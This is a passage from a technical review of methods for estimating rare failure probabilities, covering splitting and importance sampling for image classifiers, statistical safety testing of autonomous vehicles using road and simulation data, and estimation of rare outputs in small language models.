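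Webb and colleagues then tested image classification with uniform noise on every pixel and a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. On MNIST, 250 moves per round gave acceptably accurate estimates, and 1,000 gave highly accurate ones. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many inputs, and comparable accuracy required more moves. That fits the argument about step size, although two datasets are too few to establish how fast the required number of moves grows with dimension. Each splitting estimate took a few minutes, compared with about twenty minutes for 5 billion plain draws.

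They also tested a network with about 2 million parameters on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Memory limited them to 300 samples at a time. The results agreed with those from 5 million plain draws wherever failures were common enough to count. This is a looser check than the others, because with 300 samples even ideal splitting has a relative error of about 42% when the failure probability is one in a million.

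For rarer failures, Webb and colleagues had no independent value to compare their estimates with on any of the image datasets. They instead checked whether the estimate stabilized as they increased the number of moves. It did, but it would also stabilize if the chain never left one part of the failure region.

### A failure rate during robust training

Researchers can also use the failure probability to track how a network changes during training. Webb and colleagues trained an MNIST network for a further 100 passes through the data, minimising a bound on the worst-case loss for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. At several points they estimated the failure probability around 50 test images for changes of up to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

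The network already resisted most changes of 0.1 before the extra training began. The training clearly improved its resistance to changes of 0.2, but its resistance to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes. A pass/fail test at 0.1 would not have shown either effect.

The training method can also certify that an image has no failures. The share of certified images is a lower bound on the share that are robust, because the certificate uses an approximation that can reject a robust image. The share of images for which splitting finds no failures is an upper bound, as long as every nonzero estimate comes from a real failing input. Computing certificates for changes of 0.2 or 0.3 exhausted the available memory, but splitting did not.

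Splitting needs a stopping rule, because on a model that never fails the levels would keep rising without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate falls below a floor, which was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in this experiment, and then report zero. They point out that the method misses failures rarer than the floor. It also misses failures confined to a set of zero volume, such as a single point or a surface, even if an attacker could easily reach them. When a model faces a capable attacker, Webb and colleagues recommend measuring the distance to the nearest failure instead.

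### Testing against a limit

Many testers only need to know whether the failure probability is below some limit. Tit and colleagues designed a version of splitting for this question that needs much less computation. It keeps as few as two samples. At each step it discards the one with the lower score, copies the other and moves the copy 20 to 40 times while keeping its score above that of the discarded sample. The model passes unless both samples reach the failure region within a set number of steps.

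With N samples and perfect moves, the number of steps needed to bring all the samples into the failure region, not counting the final check, follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p), where p is the failure probability. For two samples and a failure probability of 10⁻³⁰, the mean is 138 and the standard deviation is about 12. A model with that failure probability gets through 167 steps about 1% of the time, and a model with a higher one does so less often. Passing only models that get through 167 steps therefore limits the chance of wrongly passing such a model to about 1%.

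| Limit on the failure probability | Steps needed | Model runs at 40 moves per step | Clean plain draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 64 | 2,560 | 4.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 167 | 6,680 | 4.6 × 10³⁰ |

The test needs little computation, but it is imprecise. With a limit of 10⁻³⁰, a model whose failure probability is 10⁻³⁶ passes only about half the time, although that probability is a million times lower than the limit. Two samples also can't measure the probability itself accurately. When the true value is 10⁻¹⁰, the typical estimate is about 10⁻¹⁴, and the average is correct only because a few runs return much higher values. Tit and colleagues report needing about four orders of magnitude less computation than Webb and colleagues, but part of that reduction comes from checking only whether the probability is below a limit, which is easier than estimating it.

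As Tit and colleagues describe it, *Scalable Quantitative Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (Teodora Baluta and colleagues, 2021) also tests whether the failure probability is below a limit, but uses plain Monte Carlo. The number of draws needed is then inversely proportional to the limit, so testing very low limits takes too many draws to be practical.

The plain test needs no score and no Markov chain, and its error rate holds for any network. For a failure limit of one in a thousand, about 4,600 draws without a failure give 99% confidence, so splitting adds little. A limit of one in a million requires about 4.6 million draws, which is still practical for a small network but not for a slow simulation. A tester has to rely on the Markov chain only for limits well below one in a million.

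*Get Global Guarantees* also defines its own robustness measure, tower robustness, which is based on a hypothesis test and is meant to make checks before deployment rigorous and efficient.

### How the limit test performed

Tit and colleagues first tried the method on a flat boundary, where the true failure probability is known. They set that probability exactly at the limit and aimed for the test to pass wrongly in 5% of runs. Across 1,000 runs at each of 15 settings, the observed rate was between 2.6% and 5.2%, so the theory holds when the geometry is simple.

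They then tested ACAS Xu, a standard verification benchmark of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had five properties to satisfy, which made 225 cases. A complete verifier proved 107 of them and found violations in 112. It could not decide the other six, including one on which it ran out of time. The splitting test used two samples, 40 moves per step and a limit of 10⁻⁵⁰.

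It passed all 107 proved cases, but also 9 of the 112 that contain violations. It gave the same verdicts in all ten repetitions. Tit and colleagues attribute the nine wrong passes to a limit that was too high, meaning that the violations have a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰.

That explanation is hard to accept for most of the nine. These networks have five inputs, and a region with 10⁻⁵⁰ of the volume of a five-dimensional box is about the size of a cube whose sides are 10⁻¹⁰ as long as the box's. Ordinary single-precision arithmetic cannot reliably represent differences that small. It seems more likely that the chains climbed towards a high score that fell just short of a violation, while the real violations lay elsewhere. It is also possible that the failure regions have no volume. Either way, agreement among the ten verdicts did not prevent error.

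The table shows the share of MNIST images that passed a verifier and the share that passed a sampling test, across four networks, for uniform noise of increasing strength. The true share of robust images lies between the two, because the verifier can prove robustness but may stop without an answer, and the sampling test may miss failures.

| Largest change per pixel | Proved by the verifier | Passed the splitting test (limit 10⁻³⁵) |
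|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

The two methods disagree on 17% of images at the smallest noise level and 63% at the largest, where the experiment cannot show which is closer to the truth. The splitting test took about a second in every row, while the verifier took between 6 and 9 seconds.

The method also ran on ImageNet photographs, which have about 150,000 input values each. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁵, it averaged 1,000 to 1,600 model runs per image, and 50% to 81% of images passed, depending on the network and the noise. The number of inputs therefore did not make the test impractical, but the ImageNet verdicts have no independent check because the available verifiers could not handle networks of this size. Each image also got only 20 moves per step, and the experiment does not show whether 20 are enough in that many dimensions.

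### Adding gradients and attacks

All these methods treat the network as a black box. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) proposes an estimator for testers with white-box access. It uses the network's gradients, which deep-learning software computes efficiently.

Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use adversarial attacks to locate vulnerable inputs and then concentrate the samples there. They compare this with the cross-entropy method and with two classical engineering approximations, which treat the boundary at the most likely failure as flat or gently curved. They report accurate estimates for a variety of models on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

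Tit and Furon acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the attack and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet's. Input size alone cannot explain this limit, because on a flat boundary, noise centred on the nearest failure works equally well in any number of dimensions. Real boundaries are curved, though, and a small mismatch in each of 150,000 directions could cause weight collapse. The 2021 splitting test did run on inputs of that size, which gives some support to Webb and colleagues' preference for splitting over importance sampling in high dimensions.

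### Benchmarks since 2025

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison so far, covers failures that are common enough to count. It evaluated 229 trained models on seven image datasets, spanning 13 training methods and ten network designs. It measured how often each model stays correct under random noise and under attack, and how much its robustness drops between training and test images.

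Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that adversarial training usually improves resistance to random noise more than methods designed for that purpose do. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. The next table gives their results for one network design on CIFAR-10. They calculate the "stays right" figures only over images that the network classified correctly without noise. The last two columns show these figures multiplied by the clean accuracy, which gives the share of all test images that the network gets right both before and after noise.

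| Training | Right without noise | Stays right, noise 0.03 | Stays right, noise 0.12 | Right before and after, noise 0.03 | Right before and after, noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| With uniform random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| Hybrid | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

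The hybrid method trains on attacked inputs chosen because all the inputs around them also fail. On the benchmark's measure, the hybrid method and adversarial training do best at both noise levels. That measure leaves out images the network got wrong to begin with, and adversarial training made those errors more common. When all images are counted, the network trained with random noise does best at the lower noise level, and even the ordinary network beats the adversarially trained one by nine percentage points. At the higher noise level, adversarial training keeps its advantage on both measures.

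Zhang and colleagues leave out misclassified images because a network that is reliably wrong is not robust in any useful sense. They found that the code for an earlier training method had included such images, and they corrected it. Both choices are defensible, but a tester comparing two models needs to know whether each published figure includes misclassified images.

The advantage at high noise also held under other kinds of noise. Under Gaussian noise of strength 0.12, the adversarially trained network was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 70.5% for a network trained on Gaussian noise. The opposite happened with the MNIST network that had learned to round its pixels, so the effect of adversarial training depends on the data. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network was right on 49.5% of images, compared with 0.05% for the network trained with uniform noise.

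The models were also more robust to noise on training images than on test images. At a noise level of 0.03, the gap was 11.4 percentage points for adversarial training and 4.8 for training with uniform noise. A tester who draws inputs from the training set would therefore overestimate the robustness of both models, especially the adversarially trained one.

None of these results concerns rare failures. The strictest measure in the benchmark is whether an image's failure probability is below 1%, which a few hundred plain random samples can determine. A model can rank first in this benchmark and still do worse than its rivals when the threshold is one in a million.

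### A baseline that came out too high

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) test splitting in *SCARCE*, replacing the usual score with a learned one. They train a second network to place failing and passing inputs in different parts of an abstract space, then score each new input by how close it is to the known failures.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on 100 MNIST images, using a million plain random draws per image as the reference. The reference failure probability averaged about 0.0040. Five versions of their method gave averages between 0.00402 and 0.00403, while ordinary subset simulation gave 0.0096, which is 2.4 times the reference value. They attribute this error to a badly set threshold that caused the baseline to count too many samples as failures.

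This comparison shows that splitting can be wrong by more than a factor of two on an easy problem if the settings are poor. The problem is easy because a failure probability of 0.004 is large enough for about 25,000 plain draws to measure it to within 10%. The comparison does not show that subset simulation overestimates in general, and Webb and colleagues found close agreement with plain draws on the same dataset. The baseline's settings came from *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which used subset simulation for a different problem, and the developers of the competing method ran the comparison.

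Wang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the estimate that holds at whatever level the tester stops. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at most 1/δ times the true value for the levels that the run has set. At 95% confidence, the estimate can therefore be up to 20 times the true value. The bound assumes that each level's estimate is not too high on average. It does not limit how far the estimate can fall below the true value, which is the more dangerous error.

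A learned score also depends on the failures used to train it, so an input that fails in a new way may lie far from all the known failures and receive a low score. Wang and colleagues have applied the same approach to the internal activations of language models, where there is no obvious score to start from.

### When the score points the wrong way

Sometimes a search needs more than one score to reach the failure region. Huang and colleagues studied explanations of image classifiers, which are maps of the pixels that mattered most for a decision. One failure they look for is a changed image that the network misclassifies even though the explanation stays almost the same. Random changes rarely cause misclassifications, so ranking images by their explanations alone would not help find them. They first rank the images by how close they are to being misclassified, then switch to the similarity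 of the explanations once misclassified images appear.

This worked because they knew which two conditions made up the failure. With an unfamiliar model, a tester may be following a score that leads to only some of the failures. Suppose the credit model refuses an application in two situations. In the first, twelve particular features all move in the harmful direction by more than 0.04, which has a probability of 10⁻¹², and the score rises steadily as inputs get closer to this situation. In the second, ten other features all do so, with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, but the score doesn't rise until the model refuses.

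Splitting moves towards the first situation. A run examines about 1.2 × 10⁸ changed applications while the ten other features keep varying at random. Each application therefore has about a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of falling into the second situation, and the whole run has about a 1% chance of finding one that does. In the other 99% of runs, the estimate is close to 10⁻¹², a hundred times too low. Repeating the test would produce much the same estimate and make it look more reliable.

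A sampler can miss a region even without such an extreme score. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, describe how a version of subset simulation that uses importance sampling can settle on a single failure region. The method recentres a single proposal distribution on the best sample in each round, so all the later draws go to whichever region produces the best samples early on. They address this by running several proposals in parallel and reusing the samples from every round.

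One of their illustrations has two Gaussian variables and a failure boundary that comes close to the centre on both the left and the right, slightly closer on the left. A method that followed only the best sample would tend to end up on the left and miss the right side, which holds a little over a third of the failure probability. This error hardly matters if the tester only needs the order of magnitude. With many separate failure regions, as there may be around a photograph, the missing share could be much larger.

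A comparison with plain draws can expose these errors only when failures are common enough to be counted. A comparison with a verifier can reveal a missed region of any size, as it did in the nine collision-avoidance cases, but it works only on networks small enough to verify and does not measure the region's size. Success on one network is also weak evidence of success on another, whose failures may have a different shape.

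Plain random sampling is useful even when it finds no failures. In the credit example, 1.2 × 10⁸ draws would almost certainly miss both situations, but the tester could still report with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. That bound is 250 times higher than the true probability, but its validity doesn't depend on how the score behaves. The splitting estimate of 10⁻¹² looks far more precise but is 100 times too low.

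## Simulated and real driving

In a driving test, the perturbation distribution covers the behavior of other road users and conditions such as weather and light, rather than pixel noise, and a failure is usually a crash. If ten nearby road users each choose a speed and a direction twice a second, a minute of traffic takes 2,400 numbers to describe. An hour takes 144,000, nearly as many as an ImageNet photograph.

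### Counting crashes on the road

The most direct test is to drive on real roads, where traffic doesn't have to be modeled. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles this would take, using the 2013 US rates for human drivers as benchmarks.

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
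|---|---|---|---|
| that the rate is no higher than this, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| what the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| that the rate is lower, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row is the zero-failure bound of about 3/N. Measuring a failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, however rare failures are. The bottom row allows a 20% chance of not detecting that a safer car is safer.

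A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers about 22 million miles a year. It would take 12.5 years to drive the smallest mileage in the deaths column and about 500 years to drive the largest. Google's test fleet had driven only 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that road testing alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale, and that developers would need other methods, including simulation.

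### What driverless miles can now measure

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, more than any figure in the injury and crash columns. The company reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 such crashes, against about 1,026 expected from human drivers. A count of 185 has a relative error of about 7%, so road data can now measure this rate well.

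The rate of serious injuries is much harder to measure. Over the 220 million miles to March 2026, Waymo's safety data show 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. This implies about three crashes instead of 50. Even if the human benchmark is exact, a count this small is consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 82% to 99%. The data therefore show a large improvement but give only a rough estimate of the rate of these crashes. If that rate is three per 220 million miles, measuring it to within 20% would take about 7 billion miles.

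Waymo's comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. At the national human rate, 270 million miles would produce about three deaths. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles in the table. The billions of miles in the other rows are for measuring precisely or detecting small improvements. A record of no more than two deaths in about 580 million miles would show an improvement over human drivers, and if the fleet's death rate were really 80% lower than theirs, it would have an 87% chance of achieving that record. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, it would need another year and a half to reach 580 million miles and more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion.

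These results depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's figures imply a benchmark of about 380 injury crashes per 100 million miles, roughly five times the national rate of 77 reported injuries. This is probably partly because Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets, whereas the national rate includes long motorway journeys. The national rate also leaves out unreported injuries. Waymo's own rate is about 68 injury crashes per 100 million miles, only slightly below the national figure. The local benchmark is the fairer comparison, and Waymo's advantage would disappear only if that benchmark were more than five times too high.

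The figures come from the company, although Quartz (2026) reported that the research had passed peer review and that Waymo also reports its crashes to federal safety authorities. Quartz also noted that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance, so the record provides little evidence about other roads. The record also pools miles from several years, during which the software can change. A developer who wants to know whether last week's update made the car more dangerous has hardly any relevant miles and has to rely on simulation.

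### Rarity and dimension as separate problems

Kalra and Paddock's formulas depend on the failure rate but not on the number of variables needed to describe traffic. Road tests take so long because crashes are rare. In the preprint *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) named this problem and called it "completely different" from the curse of dimensionality. When the events that matter are rare, nearly all the data contain little information about them, however many variables there are.

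Their mathematical argument concerns training, in which a neural network learns from a gradient averaged over many samples. If ordinary driving adds random variation to this average but contributes nothing to it overall, discarding the ordinary samples leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If squared gradients are also typically as large in ordinary driving as in critical driving, discarding those samples cuts the variance at least in proportion to the share of critical samples. When one sample in a million is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million.

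This helps when a tester trains a network to make simulated traffic more dangerous. It does not improve a plain failure count, because every uneventful drive already counts as zero.

Liu and Feng also explain that importance sampling, the usual remedy for rare events, suffers from weight collapse when there are many variables. They give this as the reason most driving tests based on importance sampling cover only short scenarios with few road users. Deep learning, the usual way to handle many variables, struggles when useful examples are rare.

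In a later article with almost the same title (*Nature Communications*, 2024), Liu and Feng include high dimension in their definition of the curse of rarity. Keeping the two separate, as the earlier article does, is more useful to a tester, because only rarity raises the number of draws that plain Monte Carlo needs.

### Sampling drivers instead of every action

One way to limit the number of variables is to sample each driver's general behaviour instead of every movement. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) did this in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They simulated six vehicles, including the one under test, on about 2 km of the I-80 motorway in California. They used a neural network trained on recordings of real traffic to control the other five.

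Each simulation used randomly sampled starting positions, headings and speeds, as well as randomly sampled values for the 404 weights in the last layer of the driver network. Different weights produce different driving styles. The problem had about 500 dimensions, and a longer drive would not add any, because the same weights determine a driver's behaviour throughout.

They used the cross-entropy method to learn a proposal that made dangerous traffic more common. To keep the importance-sampling weights stable, they let the average of each network weight move by no more than 0.01 and left the spread and correlations unchanged. The learned proposal boxed in the tested car and made the vehicles behind it about 20% faster. In the same simulator, it produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events (times to collision below a chosen threshold) as plain Monte Carlo.

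Importance sampling saves fewer simulations once those used to learn the proposal are counted. For a controller that relied mainly on lidar (laser distance measurements), 1.3 million plain simulations gave an estimated probability of 12 in a million for the rarest event. An estimate from 100,000 importance-sampling draws had a standard error of 8.9 in a million, but learning the proposal had taken another 500,000 simulations. Using all 600,000 simulations for plain Monte Carlo would have reduced the standard error to about 4.5 in a million.

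For a controller that used camera images, O'Kelly and colleagues reused the settings they had already found and needed only 20,000 simulations to learn a proposal. At the rarest threshold, the variance was about 2.5 times lower than plain Monte Carlo would give for the same total number of simulations.

In seven of the eight tabulated comparisons, the importance-sampling estimate was also lower than the plain one. Several of these differences could be due to chance, and the comparisons are not independent because they share simulations. But the same pattern would appear if the proposal distribution rarely produced some kinds of dangerous traffic.

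### Changing only the critical moments

A proposal can also leave nearly all of the traffic unchanged, as in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). The simulated cars normally behave as in recorded traffic, but at selected moments a selected car may make a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability that a neural network has learned.

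This keeps the weights manageable over a long drive. The traffic has as many variables as before, but only a few of them affect the weights.

Feng and colleagues trained the network by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from rewards for the results of its actions. The reward penalised crashes that had large weights, since these make an estimate unstable. They trained only on critical moments, identified by a measure of how likely a crash was in the next second or so. In a simpler task of just causing crashes, this selection removed 99.3% of the time steps. Training on the rest succeeded, while ordinary reinforcement learning on all the data made no progress.

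In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. Plain Monte Carlo needed 190 million tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, and the new method needed an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. At a simulated German roundabout, the number of tests fell from 8.9 million to 3,760. The 91,000 does not include training, but the trained traffic can be reused for many tests. Without further training, the same traffic also tested a different driving system about 1,000 times faster than plain Monte Carlo.

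The crash rate in the altered highway traffic was about 20,000 times higher than in normal traffic. The 91,000 tests contained nearly 300 crashes, but because their weights were unequal, these were only about as informative as 30 crashes in normal traffic.

In an earlier design, Feng and colleagues gathered training data with the same proposal they were training. Crashes became much more common during training, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. Gathering the data with a fixed proposal solved the problem. They could detect the error because they had also run 234 million tests in normal simulated traffic. Those tests contained only about 37 crashes, so the crash rate estimated from them has a relative error of about 16%.

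If the network has not learned to provoke a type of crash, that type stays about as rare as before, and a test of 91,000 drives will usually miss it.

### Learning where the failures are

In *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, Arief, Cen and colleagues learn a description of the failure region by training a small neural network to separate failing inputs from passing ones. They find the learned region's dominating points, build the same kind of shifted mixture as Bai and colleagues, and run the real model on inputs drawn from that mixture.

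They tested a traffic-sign classifier on images with 1,024 pixel values, adding Gaussian noise to each pixel. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), an extended version of the same work, adds a nine-second driving scenario in which one car cuts in front of the tested car while another follows close behind. The next table gives the number of draws needed to reach a relative error of 20% in the driving scenario and 10% for the traffic signs. The methods labelled "upper bound" deliberately overestimate the failure probability.

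| Method | Cut-in scenario: draws | Estimate divided by reference | Traffic signs: draws | Estimate divided by reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 431,000 | 1 | 18.2 million | 1 |
| Deep importance sampling | 179,000 | 1.01 | 419,000 | 1.02 |
| Upper bound | 32,000 | 5.3 | 118,000 | 14.3 |
| Upper bound, refined in rounds | 40,000 | 2.5 | 199,000 | 9.5 |

Deep importance sampling reduced the number of draws by a factor of 2.4 in the driving scenario and 43 for the traffic signs. The extended paper also reports a factor of about 650 for even rarer errors, but this compares against a calculated number of plain Monte Carlo draws rather than an actual run.

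The close agreement on traffic signs cannot confirm an error as small as 2%, because the reference estimate is too imprecise. With a failure probability of about two in a million, its 18.2 million plain draws contain only about 36 failures and have a relative error of 17%, not 10%.

Finding the first 100 dominating points for the traffic signs took 72 hours, and many more remained. In that time, a computer classifying 70 images a second would have completed all 18.2 million plain draws. The method is therefore more attractive when each model run is slow, as in a detailed driving simulation.

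### An upper bound instead of an estimate

Deep importance sampling can miss failures that lie outside the learned region. The upper-bound method, which Arief and colleagues call Deep-PrAE, is designed to prevent this by making the region large enough to contain every possible failure. It then estimates the probability of the whole region. This estimate is too high because it counts inputs in the region that pass the test as failures.

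The guarantee requires the failure region to be *orthogonally monotone*, meaning that if a set of disturbances causes a failure, increasing any of them still results in failure. An input that is milder in every respect than a known safe input must therefore be safe, so the method can rule out all such inputs and treat the rest as possible failures.

This assumption holds for the credit model that refuses when all 30 features move the harmful way by more than 0.04, but not for the model that refuses only when income falls by between 0.01 and 0.02, because a larger fall leads to an approval. In driving, the assumption is plausible for some variables, such as how hard the car in front brakes. It is much less plausible for pixel noise, since changing a pixel further can correct a misclassification. The traffic-sign result was a valid upper bound, but the theorem may not explain why.

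The bound also loosens quickly as features are added. With 30 independent features, one random input is milder than another in every feature only about once in a billion pairs, so each safe example rules out very little of the space. The refined version places new examples near the edge of the learned region and repeats the fitting. In the driving scenario, this halved the overestimate but roughly doubled the computation.

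If the assumption holds, the traffic-sign test's upper bound of 29 in a million would show that the classifier meets a limit of 100 in a million, but it could not show which of two classifiers with similar error rates is better. Arief and colleagues developed deep importance sampling for such comparisons, and they acknowledge that its guarantee is much weaker. In an easier version of the traffic-sign test, the method's estimate was 9% below the reference.

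### When the traffic model is wrong

All these simulation methods estimate the failure probability under a traffic model. O'Kelly and colleagues state that the result is meaningful only as far as data can reveal the true distribution of road conditions and driver behaviour. Running more simulations reduces the sampling error but not errors in the model. For example, if a crash requires five unusual decisions by other drivers, and each is 20% more likely on real roads than in the model, the true crash rate is about 2.5 times the simulated one.

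Liu and Feng warn in their 2024 article that inaccurate simulation can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is. Rare behaviour is the hardest to model because recordings contain few examples of it. O'Kelly and colleagues cite earlier work showing that their type of driver model reproduces human speeds, accelerations, lane changes and hard braking. A model can match such common behaviour well and still be very wrong about a one-in-a-million manoeuvre. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their method can still find dangerous situations when the traffic model is inaccurate. Finding them helps engineers fix the car, but it does not make the estimated probability correct.

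Tests on a track remove only part of the uncertainty. Feng and colleagues drove a real car on a 4 km highway track and an urban track while a computer simulated the traffic around it. The car was real, but the behaviour of the other drivers still came from the model.

The growing road record allows a stronger check. A company could simulate its own cars on the streets they already serve and compare the predicted number of injury crashes with the actual number. With about 185 crashes on record, a twofold error in the simulated rate would be obvious. The three or so serious crashes would reveal only a much larger error, and the simulated death rate would remain largely unchecked.

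## Experiments on language models

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and a higher logit makes a token more likely to be chosen. Even very rare failures matter because people use these models so much. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that rate, a harmful response with a probability of one in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day.

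### What dimension means for text

A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^T texts of T tokens. With 48,262 tokens, the vocabulary size of some small models described below, there are about 10¹⁴⁰ possible prompts of 30 tokens and 10⁹³⁷ possible answers of 200 tokens. No test can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. But the relative error of plain Monte Carlo doesn't depend on the number of possible texts, just as it doesn't depend on the number of features in the credit model.

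Splitting and importance sampling are harder to apply to text than to images. Making a pixel slightly brighter usually changes the score only slightly, but a token can only be replaced with a different one, which can change the meaning of the whole text. A Markov chain therefore has no small steps to take, and the distance to the nearest failure has no obvious definition.

Language models also involve two probability distributions, one over the prompts that users send and one over the answers to a single prompt. Answers vary because the model normally samples each token according to its probability. If a prompt c leads to a harmful answer with probability p(c), the failure probability in use is the average of p(c) over the prompts that users send. A tester who always takes the model's top token can measure how failures vary across prompts, but not across answers to the same prompt. Sampling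 a single prompt 10,000 times estimates p(c) for that prompt only.

### Rare outputs from random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often a random prompt makes a chosen token the model's most likely next token. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and drew prompts from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, Python code and English words, with every token drawn independently. For each distribution, they selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured using 4.3 billion random prompts. The outputs were harmless, but these measurements let them check the estimates.

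Each method had a budget of roughly 65,000 model runs. With that budget, plain random sampling finds at least one hit about half the time when the probability of a hit is 10⁻⁵ per run, 6% of the time at 10⁻⁶, and almost never at 10⁻⁹.

Wu and Hilton's first importance-sampling method keeps the tokens independent but changes their probabilities. It uses gradients to estimate how much each token in each position raises the target's logit on average, and then draws the helpful tokens more often:

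$$g_i(x) \propto q_i(x)\, e^{s_i(x)/\tau}$$

Here q_i(x) is the original probability of token x in position i, s_i(x) is its estimated effect on the target's logit, and τ controls how far the proposal moves from the original distribution. The method updates its estimates after each of 256 batches of prompts.

This approach can miss outputs that depend on combinations of tokens. For example, if the target has the highest logit only when the last two tokens match, no single token helps by itself. The second method therefore weights whole prompts by the target's logit. It explores them with a Markov chain that replaces one token at a time and uses gradients to pick promising replacements. On average, the first method did better on the one-layer model and the second on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens.

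Both methods return an estimate of zero if they find no prompt that produces the target, which often happens for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is practically impossible, so importance sampling would return zero. Yet the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the outputs as random.

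### Working with activations instead of prompts

Another approach replaces the huge set of separate prompts with a continuous space of 512 dimensions, so the tester doesn't have to search for prompts. This works because each of these models, just before choosing a token, summarises the prompt as 512 numbers, called *activations*, which completely determine the logits.

Wu and Hilton recorded a language model's activations on 65,536 random prompts and split each activation into two parts, one along a direction important for the target output and the other containing the rest. Combining every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial activations. They estimate the target's probability as the share of these that would make it the model's top choice. An efficient algorithm can compute this share without checking every combination.

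The saving depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the output. In an idealised example with independent parts and equal contributions, finding a hit takes about p^(−1/2) prompts, or 32,000 when the probability p is 10⁻⁹. If one part contributes twice as much as the other, it takes about p^(−5/9) prompts, or 100,000. If only one part contributes, there is no saving over plain Monte Carlo.

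The method makes the two parts uncorrelated in a real model, but they may still depend on each other. Using many more prompts improved the estimates up to a point, but they remained worse than those from importance sampling. Wu and Hilton concluded that the independence assumption was the main limit on accuracy.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) instead apply splitting to the activations. They fit a probability distribution to 65,536 recorded activations and start with 2,000 samples. Each sample's score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit. In each round, they keep the 40% of samples with the highest scores, copy them and move each copy 900 times. At 40% per round, reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds.

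The two activation methods avoid most zero estimates but make different errors. Recombining the parts tends to give estimates that are too high, especially for the rarest targets. Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from target to target. In a repeated test that included some deliberately difficult targets, the spread of errors between targets ranged from a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Repeated runs on the same target usually agreed to within about 25%, so repeating a run would not have revealed the larger errors.

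Much of the error seems to come from the fitted distribution. Its tails are largely a guess, because 65,536 random prompts rarely produce activations close to the failure region. Parulekar and Liu tried different tails on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal prompts:

| Fitted distribution | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 11 of 12 |
| Slightly heavier tails (Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom) | 6 of 12 |
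| Heavier tails (5 degrees of freedom, the default) | 1 of 12 |
| Heaviest tails (3 degrees of freedom) | 0 of 12 |

The choice mattered much less for two other types of prompt. A tester who does not know the true probability cannot easily tell which type they have. The sampler can also reach activations that no actual prompt produces.

Splitting on activations takes a lot of computation for models this small. On the two-layer model, one estimate took about as much arithmetic as 7.6 million plain draws. Plain draws also provide information about every target at once. Applying splitting to 256 targets would take nearly half as much arithmetic as the 4.3 billion plain draws that provided the reference values for all of them. Splitting should compare more favourably on a model with many layers, because it repeats only the final step of the model's computation.

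### How to score an estimate of zero

To rank their methods, Wu and Hilton used the *Itakura–Saito loss*, which compares an estimate p̂ with the true probability p:

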